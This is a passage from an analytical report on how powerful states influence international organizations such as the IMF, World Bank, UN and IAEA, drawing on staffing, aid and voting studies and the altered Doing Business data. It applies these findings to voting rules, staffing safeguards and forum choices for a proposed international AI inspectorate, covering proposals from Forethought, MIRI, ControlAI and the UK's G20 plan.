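Basu compares China's ambitions with how the United States influenced the internet's rules to reflect democratic values and benefit Western companies. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank are a closer parallel to WAICO, because the United States led their creation and hosts both in its capital. Even Britain, a close US ally, objected to the location. In 1946 the British economist John Maynard Keynes argued for New York because he feared that Congress and the embassies would put political pressure on staff in Washington, but the Americans insisted on Washington.

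Many people in Latin America, Africa and Asia came to see the loan conditions of these institutions as American policy. The economist John Williamson coined the phrase "Washington Consensus" in 1989 for a list of economic reforms, and it soon became a term of abuse. To governments with that history, a headquarters in Shanghai may look no more suspicious than one a few streets from the White House, and American warnings about a powerful host country may sound selective.

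Washington's influence over the IMF is a reason to worry about any dominant host, so the comparison does not remove the concern about WAICO. Formally, China will have less power in WAICO than the United States has at the IMF, where the US weighted vote lets it block major changes. But the IMF's members include nearly all large economies, including China and most of the states that complain about the IMF, so American influence meets organized opposition inside the institution. The governments most likely to oppose China are not members of WAICO.

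China has hosted a body with Western members before, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it proposed and which opened in Beijing in 2016. Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined, although the United States had urged its allies to stay out. In June 2023 the bank's Canadian communications chief, Bob Pickard, resigned and said that Communist Party members dominated it. Canada froze its ties with the bank the same day. The bank denied the charge and said an internal review had found no evidence for it, but Canada extended the freeze that December.

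## What statistical studies find about nationality, leadership and votes

Researchers try to measure how much influence governments have on international organizations in an ordinary year by counting posts, contracts, loans and votes across many countries and decades. Wuhan, Baghdad and Douma can't show this, because they drew attention when something had gone wrong there. The counts can show that outcomes favour some states on average, but rarely who arranged it.

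### Who gets the senior posts

The UN's yearbooks list about 80 of its most senior officials each year. Researchers traced the nationality of everyone listed from 1947 to 2007, then divided each country's share of the posts by its share of the world's population. Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland had the highest ratios. Sweden had about 0.1% of the world's people and 4.3% of the posts, while China averaged only 1% of the posts. In 2007, Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand still held 47% of the posts, with 12% of the world's population.

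Dividing a country's share of senior posts by its population makes small countries look very powerful, so raw shares matter too. Americans held over 30% of the senior posts in the UN's first years, and their share fell until about 1980. Most of the posts they lost went to citizens of other rich democracies, many of them US allies.

The number of embassies a country ran predicted its share of posts more reliably than its wealth or military spending did. When a country's share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of senior posts rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Governments apparently win these jobs through years of diplomacy, though an ambitious government might seek more embassies and more senior posts at the same time. The main weakness is that nationality is a poor measure of loyalty, since a Swede at the UN may never do anything for Sweden.

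Some senior UN posts routinely go to nationals of the same country. French nationals have long led peacekeeping, Americans political affairs, Russians counter-terrorism and Britons humanitarian aid, according to The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024). Chinese nationals have led the economic and social affairs department since 2007. This pattern is hard to reconcile with hiring on merit, but all five permanent members of the Security Council benefit from it, so none has much reason to object.

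Change has been slow at lower levels too. Parizek and Stephen, in *The long march through the institutions*, examined how many staff from Brazil, Russia, India and China worked at the IMF, the World Trade Organization and the UN system over about two decades. Some posts had moved from established powers to these four, but China's record was mixed and Russia did badly. Staffing followed changes in economic size only loosely. Separate figures for 35 UN bodies show that secretariats became more representative of the world's population between 1997 and 2015. Neither set of figures measures how much say the newcomers had in what their organizations did.

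### Whether officials favour their own side

A country tends to gain staff at an agency after one of its nationals becomes head or deputy head. Across 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022, the number of professional staff from that country grew about four percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would have. For a country that started with 100 professionals, that would mean roughly 20 extra after five years. Support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally, did not increase.

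These figures compare the same country at the same agency over time and show no unusual growth before the appointment, which makes it less likely that the gain was part of an existing trend. Part of the gain came with larger voluntary contributions from the leader's home government, which sometimes allow a donor to supply staff for the projects it funds. After 2010, the effect weakened for rich countries and grew stronger for developing countries. The data do not record how senior the extra staff were or whether they did anything for their governments.

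Purchasing records give more direct evidence of what staff do. At 20 UN organizations between 2013 and 2018, companies from donor countries had an advantage in winning contracts, and the presence of donors' nationals on the staff was an important part of the link between donations and contracts. Having a national as head brought no such advantage. A government worried about favouritism might therefore learn more from the nationalities of procurement officers than from that of the director-general.

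The best test of whether staff favor their home countries comes from the World Bank, which lends to governments for development projects. *Divided loyalties?* (Heinzel 2021) studied more than 50,000 contracts in 1,729 projects and compared the same project supervisors when they worked in their home countries and abroad. Local companies were 19 to 21 percentage points more likely to win a contract when the supervisor was at home. The gap shrank to about six points once the study accounted for everything that differed between countries in a given year.

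This could be favouritism, but it also fits the Bank's aim of giving local companies more work so that the money stays in the poorer country. Heinzel therefore checked how often projects used restricted bidding, which shuts out competitors and is a common warning sign of corruption. It was seven or eight percentage points less common when supervisors worked in their home countries, though the strictest comparison found no difference. He concludes that the supervisors were probably using local knowledge to find good suppliers.

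The result should reassure anyone who assumes that staff will always serve their own country, but Heinzel could establish the nationality of only 49% of supervisors. The data also would not reveal whether a supervisor had helped a friend in an open competition, for example by passing on a rival's price.

An official's politics can matter as well as their nationality. The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble and attaches conditions, some of which cut wages or make it easier to dismiss workers. Copelovitch and Rickard (2021), in *Partisan Technocrats*, compared these labour conditions with the politics of the IMF's managing directors from 1983 to 2012. They scored each director by the economic policies in their former party's manifesto. The predicted number of labour conditions in a loan was 4.01 under a director as right-leaning as Christine Lagarde and 2.48 under one as left-leaning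 as Michel Camdessus. Greece's loans fit the pattern, with four labour conditions in 2010 under the Socialist Dominique Strauss-Kahn and eleven in 2012 under Lagarde.

The analysis covers only six directors, and many other things changed when one replaced another. The scoring is also odd in places, with Rodrigo de Rato, a minister from Spain's conservative party, rated the most left-leaning of the six. Copelovitch and Rickard are themselves cautious about claiming that the directors' politics caused the difference.

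The evidence about lower-ranking officials is firmer because there are many more of them. Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, followed 835 IMF mission chiefs, the officials who lead its work on a particular country. They used a method from research on how judges differ in sentencing similar crimes. Countries received more loan conditions when their mission chief had been unusually demanding in other countries. A chief one standard deviation tougher than average (tougher than roughly five in six colleagues) added about 6%, or 2.2 conditions.

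The method works only if the IMF does not send its toughest officials to the countries in the worst trouble. Lang and colleagues found that a country's economic and political situation did not predict what sort of chief it would get. They also found that chiefs trained in strongly free-market economics departments were more likely to demand spending cuts and deregulation. This can happen without any instruction from a government, so a rule like Article 100 of the UN Charter would not prevent it.

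IMF mission chiefs' opinions made no clear difference when the borrower was a close American ally. Lang and colleagues suggest that powerful states leave staff alone on most cases and step in when they care about the result. If so, staff at an AI inspectorate would rarely be left alone, because the United States and China would care about almost every inspection of a frontier lab.

### What a seat is worth

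Ten of the Security Council's fifteen members serve two-year terms, so researchers can compare the aid a country receives before, during and after its term. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, found that American aid to a country rose by 59% when it joined the Council, and UN aid by 8%. For a typical developing country, this meant an extra $16 million from the United States and $1 million from the UN, according to an article reproduced by Global Policy Forum.

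The timing is the strongest part of the evidence. Aid rose when a country was elected and fell when it left, and the increase was larger in years with important diplomatic events, when a vote would have been worth more. Kuziemko and Werker report that the rise in UN aid seems to have come mainly from UNICEF, the UN children's agency. At the time of their paper, every head of UNICEF had been American. But extra aid does not prove that a government changed its vote, since some governments may have been paid for votes they would have cast anyway.

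In *Development aid and international politics*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) found a similar pattern at the World Bank, using data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004. Temporary Council members received more projects, even after the analysis allowed for economic and political conditions, but their loans were no larger. The Bank's major shareholders may have pushed for these projects, or its managers may have tried to please the shareholders without being asked, but the data can't show which. A large shareholder might also prefer to reward some governments through an international lender because direct payments would be harder to defend at home.

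Ashwin Kaja and Eric Werker reported in 2010 that developing countries with a seat on the World Bank's board received more than twice as much from its main lending arm as those without one, an average of about $60 million more. They thought the board's culture was a more likely explanation than its votes, since directors rarely oppose one another's loans. They found no significant effect at the arm that lends to the poorest countries, where a formula plays a larger role in dividing the money. But governments that plan to borrow heavily may also try harder to get a seat, so the seat itself may not explain the extra lending.

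*Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) reports that countries are more likely to be elected to the Council if they give more foreign aid. Generous donors may also be active in diplomacy and have good relations with many countries, so this does not prove that their aid bought the votes.

### The altered "Doing Business" data

The averages don't show how pressure reaches the staff who enter the data. The World Bank's "Doing Business" report is an unusually well-documented case of such pressure. From 2003 the Bank scored countries on how easy their rules made it to run a company, and by 2017 it ranked 190 economies. Governments advertised good results to investors and complained about bad ones.

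In late 2017, the draft of the World Bank's Doing Business 2018 report ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Chinese officials had already complained to the Bank's leaders about the country's rank. The Bank was also asking its members for more capital and wanted China's support. Staff tried several ways of raising the score, including adding data from Hong Kong. They eventually changed China's figures on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and the Bank published China's rank as 78th.

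The Bank suspended the report in August 2020 after employees raised concerns about the data. That December it published corrections, which put China back at 85th and moved Saudi Arabia from 62nd to 63rd in the 2020 edition. The board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible.

In September 2021 the lawyers reported that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had put pressure on staff over China, and that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and one of her advisers had pressed for specific changes. In the Saudi case, staff had altered data so that Saudi Arabia would replace Jordan as the most improved country, but the lawyers found no evidence that the president's office or the board was involved. Several employees said they had kept quiet because they feared retaliation. The Bank ended "Doing Business" the same day it published the findings.

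Georgieva, who by then led the IMF, denied pressing anyone to alter data. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the report in 2017, said she had never put pressure on him. Her defenders, including the economist Joseph Stiglitz, called the investigation unfair. The IMF's board questioned both Georgieva and the lawyers. In October 2021 it decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly, and it kept her in office. The dispute was about her role, since the Bank itself had admitted that the data were wrong.

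Lang and colleagues mention another allegation about the same index, that staff had marked Chile down because they disliked its left-wing government. An outside audit found no evidence of this, but the suspicion also hurt the index's reputation.

Bank managers who wanted a large member's goodwill could change the data on their own. China did not control the Bank, and nobody has shown that a Chinese official told it which number to change. The index also made it easy to raise a country's rank. So many countries had similar scores that an increase of less than one point out of 100 moved China up seven places.

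A body that ranked countries or AI models for safety would face the same temptation, with more money at stake. A company could lose customers by dropping a few places, and its government could complain on its behalf. Many test results would depend on judgements, such as how many attempts a model gets or whether a half-correct answer counts. Someone could change one of these judgements after seeing the draft and call it a correction. The Bank's replacement index, "Business Ready", began in 2024 and publishes its underlying data, so outsiders can recalculate the scores. An AI body could not publish its data as freely, because releasing test questions about dangerous abilities would help people cheat on the tests and would also help attackers.

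### What keeps a secretariat independent

Ranjit Lall, a political scientist, compared the performance of more than 50 international organizations, using assessments by donor governments. He also surveyed senior officials about how much freedom each secretariat had in practice to set the agenda, avoid vetoes and raise money from non-state sources. Organizations whose secretariats had more freedom performed better. The independence written into an organization's rules was a poor predictor of both its secretariat's freedom in practice and its performance.

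Lall argues that this freedom is protected by having partners outside governments, such as charities and companies, that will defend the organization and help fund it, and by doing work that governments find difficult to monitor. The comparison depends heavily on the opinions of a few rich governments, which may give high marks to organizations they like. Governments may also leave an organization alone because it already works well.

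Both protections would cause problems for an AI body. Its most useful partners would include the frontier labs, and a secretariat that relied on their support to resist governments might become too close to the companies it inspected. Suspicious governments also fear work they can't easily monitor, as UNSCOM's hidden antennas showed.

An organization can also follow a powerful member without receiving orders. *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu 2026) uses 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organizations between 2007 and 2024. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, organizations with no original mandate for AI began recruiting for AI work only if the state that mattered most to them had made it a priority. Organizations dominated by the United States also did less on climate after Trump's election in 2016. Interviews with 14 staff members suggested that senior officials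 were anticipating what the main state wanted, hoping to keep its money and attention.

Job advertisements show what an organization plans to do, which may differ from what it achieves. The finding still matters for AI oversight, because a secretariat that depended mainly on the US or Chinese government might quietly lose interest in a risk when that government did, without anyone breaking a rule.

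### When states leave

Governments seldom carry out threats to leave. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organizations between 1945 and the mid-2010s. In their 2019 analysis, nationalism at home was not a main cause, but states were more likely to leave when their foreign policy had moved away from the other members', when another important member had left, and when few members were democracies.

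Some of this fits the American cases. Britain, for example, left UNESCO a year after the United States did. But the data end before Trump took office. The 66 withdrawals he ordered in January 2026 equal about a third of the withdrawals made by all governments combined over roughly 70 years. The comparison is rough, since several of the 66 are parts of the UN rather than organizations with their own members. Even so, past averages are a poor guide to this administration.

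In later work, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe leaving an international organization as a way of bargaining. Leaving sometimes produces reforms, and many states eventually return, but it also harms a state's reputation as a partner. That harm is hard to measure because a government that leaves has often already quarrelled with the other members.

### From aid to safety inspection

In these studies, rich states have most of the influence, above all the United States. US aid to a country rises when that country joins the Security Council, US allies are unaffected by an IMF official's opinions, and the subjects that organizations take up depend partly on US priorities. These findings support the reply of China's defenders that Western governments have long used similar methods.

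This imbalance may come partly from the data. The United States publishes detailed aid figures going back to the 1940s, while China's are much harder to obtain, and several of the studies cover only years before China became a major donor. American influence was therefore easier to detect, and the results do not show that Chinese influence is small today.

Findings about aid are also a doubtful guide to inspection. A development bank can give a friendly government one more project with little effect on anyone else, and few people will notice. Rival governments would read an inspector's report on a frontier lab closely, and some would have engineers able to check it, so small favours should be harder to hide.

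Other differences point the opposite way. In the aid studies, rich states influence what happens to poorer ones, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to examine the rich states themselves. A single false finding about a dangerous model could matter far more than a 6% bias in loan conditions, yet it would barely change an average. None of these studies measures whether inspectors' findings favour particular countries, and there are so few international inspectorates that a good statistical test may never be possible.

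## Voting rules and seats that could prevent capture

Governments have tried many alternatives to one state, one vote. Commodity organizations began weighting votes after the First World War, and the IMF and World Bank did so after the Second, according to the online survey *lit review of some international organisations*. Developing countries campaigned against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s.

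### Weighted votes and the blocking share

The IMF's most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so any member with more than 15% can block them alone. In 2019 the United States had 16.52%, according to *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019). No other country comes close to being able to block a decision alone, though several could do so together.

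Votes at the IMF depend mostly on quotas, the amounts members pay in. According to the IMF, the formula that guides quotas gives 50% of the weight to the size of a country's economy, 30% to its openness to trade and finance, 15% to how much its international payments fluctuate and 5% to its reserves. About 5.5% of all votes are "basic votes", split equally among members. Changing quotas takes an 85% majority and the consent of any member whose own quota would change, so a country whose economy has outgrown its quota can't get more votes unless the United States agrees.

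In December 2010 the IMF agreed on reforms that would give China and other growing economies more votes. More than four years later most members had approved them, but the United States had not, because it needed authorization from Congress (Congressional Research Service, 2015). Congress gave it in December 2015, and the reforms took effect the next month. By then 149 of the 189 members, with 94.04% of the votes, had accepted the main amendment, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*. Without the American share, the total would have been about 77%.

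The reforms did not even threaten the United States' power to block decisions, since they left it with about 16.5% of the vote. *Voting Share Reform at the IMF* points out that OECD members also kept an overwhelming majority. Outside Brazil, Russia, India and China, the developing world's share fell by three percentage points. China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013, while it was still waiting for Congress to approve the reforms.

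An American official could cite this episode to show that a blocking share works, because no majority could use such a body to force US labs to hand over technology. A Chinese official could cite it to show that a body in which the US has a blocking share has to wait for Congress. One reply is to give both countries a blocking share. If an AI body needed 85% of the vote to act and each country held 16%, neither could use the body against the other, but each could also block any action against itself. Smaller states would then need both governments' consent for any reform.

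### Double majorities and chambers

The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, had to satisfy donors who wanted weighted votes and recipients who wanted equal ones. Under its 1994 compromise, when members can't reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of countries that supply 60% of the contributions. This means neither donors nor recipients can pass anything alone, and a decision can be blocked by more than 40% of the countries or by donors supplying more than 40% of the money. The Facility's council normally decides by consensus.

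A double majority would give the AI-leading states some protection from a large majority without letting them run the body themselves. It could also produce more deadlock, because opponents would have two ways to defeat every proposal. A single state could block a proposal alone only if it supplied more than 40% of the money, so the United States might find this rule less reassuring than the IMF's.

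The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, lets groups of countries with shared interests block decisions. Its council has 36 members. Major consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining and major exporters have four seats each, and each of these groups forms a voting chamber. Developing countries in the other seats form a fourth. If the council can't reach consensus, most substantive decisions need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and a majority in any chamber can block them. The Nixon administration outlined a system of this kind in 1970, according to UNCLOS Debate, a website that collects arguments about the law of the sea.

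Blocking a decision in a chamber of four takes three votes, so an investor country that dislikes a rule has to persuade two of the other three members. Critics cited in UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement does not give U.S. a true veto* object that the United States, which has never joined, would not have a veto over most decisions. They are right, because a chamber protects a country only when enough other members share its interest. The United States and China might vote together against a rule that slowed every frontier lab, but they would be unlikely to when one of them wanted to inspect the other.

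Once the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it, according to the treaty text reproduced by the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library. A minority can therefore protect a recommended plan but can't easily stop one. An AI body could apply the same rule to inspections, which would go ahead unless a large majority objected. This would alarm a state that feared false accusations, but it would also make it much harder for an ally of the accused state to block an inspection.

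### Reserved seats and vetoes

Each year, the outgoing Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency gives seats on the next Board to the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and to the most advanced member in any listed region not represented among those ten. In practice, these designated members fill 13 of the 35 seats, and the full membership elects the other 22. The leading nuclear states therefore don't have to win an election to get a seat. The United States lost its seat on the former UN human rights commission in an election in 2001.

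A country with a reserved seat on the IAEA Board can still be outvoted, because each member has one vote and most decisions need only a simple majority. China and Russia both have designated seats, and both were outvoted in September 2026 when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Reserved seats on an AI body would let the United States and China see the evidence and argue their case, but would not be enough for either country to block a decision.

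Choosing the states would also be harder in AI. Nuclear industries take decades to build, so the Agency's list changes little, but a country could enter or leave the top ten in AI within a year or two. If the outgoing board made the choice, newcomers would suspect it of protecting its allies. A published measure, such as the number of recent models above a certain size, would leave less room for favouritism but would give governments a reason to build more such models.

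The Security Council's veto gives the strongest protection to those who have it, though a permanent member has to vote no to use it. If it abstains, a resolution can still pass with nine votes. Neither the United States nor China could capture a body in which the other had a veto, but either could paralyse it. A veto can also protect allies, as Russia's did for Syria in 2017.

A body without vetoes would probably lose its most important members, but a veto over new rules does not have to include a veto over inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, called a challenge inspection. The executive council can stop it only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. No government has demanded such an inspection, so it is unclear whether a powerful state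 would let the inspectors in.

### Three rules in an invented AI body

Suppose an AI inspectorate has 12 member states and 100 weighted votes. A and B are rival states that have most of the frontier labs between them, and they have 30 and 20 votes. C, a smaller developer allied with A, has eight. D, E and F make chips or host large data centers, and have eight, six and four. The other six, G to L, have no labs or chip plants and have four votes each.

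The body could use one of three rules:

- Under weighted voting, a proposal needs 75 of the 100 votes.
- Under a double majority, it needs 60% of the members, which means eight of the 12, and 60 votes.
- Under chamber voting, each member has one vote and a proposal needs eight. It fails if a majority opposes it in any of three chambers: the developers (A to C), the suppliers (D to F) and the rest (G to L).

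The table shows what happens to five proposals if everyone votes.

| Proposal | Opponents | In favour | Weighted | Double majority | Chambers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect a data center in A | A | 11 members, 70 votes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Inspect a data center in B | B, G, H | 9 members, 72 votes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Pause the largest training runs | A, C | 10 members, 62 votes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
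| Make developers share their models | A, C, D, E, F | 7 members, 44 votes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Keep inspection reports from G to L | G to L | 6 members, 76 votes | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Under weighted voting, only the proposal against the six states with no labs passes. If each state had one vote and a simple majority decided, the first four proposals would pass and that one would fail. If A and B also had vetoes, no proposal would pass.

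Under weighted voting, A can block alone, while B needs at least six more votes. G to L can't block even together. Under the double majority, any five members can block, as can any group with more than 40 votes, a total A can reach with partners holding at least 11. Under chamber voting, any five members can block, as can two developers, two suppliers or four of the other members.

Chamber voting puts B at a disadvantage despite looking balanced, because A can usually count on C to help it block proposals in the developers' chamber, where B has no ally. China would probably see itself as B and demand that the chamber include a developer state friendlier to it, and the United States would object. Much of the bargaining over such a rule would be about which states belonged in which chamber.

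The weights are just as contentious. Suppose they represent each member's computing power and B doubles its own, from 20 units to 40. The total rises to 120, B's share rises to 33% and A's falls to exactly 25%. The other members can now reach the required 75% without A, so A can no longer block a decision, even though it has as many chips as before. B now can. A would therefore have a reason to buy more chips, and a state that closed a data center for safety reasons would lose votes.

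A body meant to slow an AI race should not weight votes by computing power, because states could then gain votes by adding more of it. Such a rule would, however, encourage governments to declare their chips, which inspectors need to know about. Alternatives to counting computing power include weighting votes by dues, or fixing the weights when states sign and revising them rarely. The IMF's experience suggests that members who benefit from old weights would then resist changing them.

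### Voting terms in proposals for AI bodies

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has taken its model from Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global communications satellite system. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would stay at or above 50.5% as new members joined. For 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so the United States needed the support of at least some European members.

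If members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for budgets, contracts, launches and some other matters. The three non-European allies could then meet it together, so the Europeans could not block a decision permanently. The United States still needed some allied support.

Intelsat's voting weights depended on expected telephone traffic, and the chosen measure favoured the United States because it included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. The United States had many of those because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Countries would have similar arguments over any measure of AI capacity.

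The other members accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped its share of the votes at 40%. A similar bargain would be less attractive in AI, because the early decisions may matter most and additional votes might come too late.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would depend on equity, of which the United States would hold 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and countries that followed the rules 10% between them. Other countries and companies could buy the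 remaining 23%, but companies would not get votes.

The United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If all the equity carried votes, the nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, barely above two-thirds.

If companies bought the whole 23% and only the remaining 77% counted, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes, enough to reach two-thirds without anyone else. Under the founders' condition, it would still need the support of five other founders. But the draft treaty at the end of Forethought's proposal leaves out that condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes, so under that text the United States might be able to make even the major decisions alone.

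Forethought's proposal backs up votes with technical checks. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt its models and split the key among the nine founders, so that six would have to cooperate to unlock them. Every founder's leaders would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. These checks matter because half of the computing power would be in the United States, which could otherwise ignore a vote it had lost.

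Under Forethought's plan, China could buy equity but would not be a founder. Beijing would fairly see the plan as an American project with a few checks by allies. Forethought concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but argues that Washington would probably not accept a broader group and that the most likely alternative is American control without those checks. It offers the plan tentatively and expects many of the details to be wrong.

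*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would require the United States and China to agree on every new decision of the Executive Council, and would let either country veto decisions by the technical body. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, would have to approve in writing any training run that uses more than 10²² arithmetical operations.

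Neither the United States nor China could capture such a body, but everyone else would have to trust them both. The Council could add members, and it could invite other parties to its discussions without giving them a vote. The draft defends this arrangement as reflecting who leads in AI, and says that having fewer decision-makers makes the agreement easier to update. Brazil or India could object that the two countries would be writing limits for the whole world.

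The draft handles deadlock less well. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general can tighten the training limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. One government could restore the looser limit by refusing to agree. Developers can get more capability from the same amount of computing every year, so a limit grows weaker if nobody updates it. The emergency limit could instead stay in force until both governments voted to lift it, though each would then worry more about who became director-general.

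MIRI's *Summary* (2026) states that the Council approves challenge inspections and acts by unanimous consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't let a country do this. The draft partly makes up for it by having the two countries monitor each other with their own intelligence agencies, but that gives third countries little they can verify.

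*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposed a 20-year halt on the most powerful models. The plan's international commission would have an executive board similar to the Security Council, with vetoes for the major states. A major state could help keep the halt in place by vetoing an early end to it, or undermine it by vetoing the punishment of a violator. The same voting rule can therefore make a body stricter or weaker, depending on what happens when members fail to agree.

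Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organization certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting AI safety standards. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and restrict AI chip exports to those countries. Losing a certification vote could therefore harm a country far more than losing a vote in the UN General Assembly. A majority could threaten American trade if each state had one vote, and the United States and its allies could threaten Chinese trade if votes were weighted towards them. One safeguard would be to let a country keep its certificate unless a large majority of the other members voted to withdraw it.

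*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and recommended that a network of national AI safety institutes oversee audits, with authority to pause dangerous development. The institutes, rather than voting diplomats, would then make most decisions, but China would still ask which institutes belonged to the network and who chose them.

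### The Manchester Compact and smaller forums

Governments that distrust a large assembly can also negotiate in a smaller group. The United States did this with Intelsat in 1962, when it decided within a month of passing its satellite law to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations. It feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and that developing countries would demand equal votes. It also insisted on including Japan, Canada and Australia to balance the Europeans.

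Britain wants to use the G20, which consists of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union, and which it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
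- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The G20 has no treaty, no permanent staff and no formal voting rule. Its members normally decide by consensus, so neither the United States nor China should need to fear being outvoted. China, which had no part in writing the G7's code for AI developers, would also be involved from the beginning. Support for human control extends beyond the West. At the G20 summit in November 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India called for a global compact on AI and said that humans must remain ultimately responsible for decisions, Deccan Herald reported.

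Even so, a Trump White House official said in September 2026 that Washington would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). That month some governments supported the objectives of an "AI Prosperity Compact", including training and apprenticeships, but their support was voluntary, according to the G20 Research Group. Burnham's third guardrail would be much harder to agree on, because somebody would have to choose the independent experts.

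Consensus at the G20 is also only a custom. Trump boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and South Africa issued a leaders' declaration over American objections. Trump then said South Africa would not be invited in 2026, when the United States had the chair. A small forum can protect its members from being outvoted and still give its host a great deal of power.

Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Russian and Chinese officials may doubt this, since Britain is a close American ally and its AI Security Institute is preparing the international standards that the G20 will discuss. Other countries object that the G20 covers only about half of the UN's members, even counting those represented through the European and African unions. It leaves out most of Latin America and the Caribbean, as well as Singapore,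 Israel and the United Arab Emirates, which have their own AI developers.

Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing" and describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable. If consensus fails, Britain could go ahead with whoever agrees. But Beijing would see a compact without China as much like the G7's code, and few in Washington would trust one that included China but not the United States. Britain's institute is due to publish details of its standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, which would at least let Chinese and American officials object before the text is settled.

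## Staffing, information and exit rules that could prevent capture

Even a well-designed voting rule would not stop an inspector from copying a file or a secretariat from slanting a report before governments vote on it. Other safeguards cover whom the organization hires, what its staff can see, how far its powers extend and how a member can leave.

### Hiring and loyalty

Career posts are the oldest answer to the fear that staff will serve their home governments, since seconded officials depend on the government that lent them. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official seconded to the UN, applied for asylum in the United States in February 1983. The UN let his contract lapse that December, although his department wanted to keep him. The UN's staff tribunal ruled against him, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice found no legal error in the ruling. Other seconded officials could see that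 they might also lose their UN jobs if they broke with their governments.

Fixed terms are a compromise between career posts and secondment. The OPCW, the chemical weapons agency, employs its own professional staff, but normally for no more than seven years. The drawback is that staff near the end of a contract start thinking about their next employer, which in AI would often be a frontier lab or a ministry.

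A cooling-off period, which bars former inspectors from such jobs for a time, deals with this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods among the company's rules for outside evaluators. Labs and evaluators have also discussed banning people from working inside two labs at once, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). A long cooling-off period would deter many of the best candidates unless the body paid them throughout. A year might be enough, since secrets about training methods lose value fast.

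Nationality limits address the fear that one country will fill the staff. The UN gives each member a "desirable range" of posts, based mostly on its dues and on membership itself, but the range covers only some professional posts and isn't a hard cap. A hard cap of 15% per nationality would allow at most 15 Americans and 15 Chinese among 100 inspectors. If most qualified people came from those two countries, the body would have to leave posts empty or hire weaker candidates. A cap therefore makes more sense for senior posts than for engineers.

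Mixed-nationality teams, like those UNMOVIC sent to Iraq, are easier to arrange. Requiring inspectors from two rival states to sign every record would make false entries harder to add, but it would also let either inspector delay a true entry by refusing to sign. The body could publish both versions when they disagree.

METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, recently disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the independence rules that accountants follow. The comparison is fair, but few people outside the labs can do this work, and a rule that excluded everyone with friends at a lab might exclude most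 of them. Disclosure doesn't remove these ties, but it lets readers decide how far to trust a finding.

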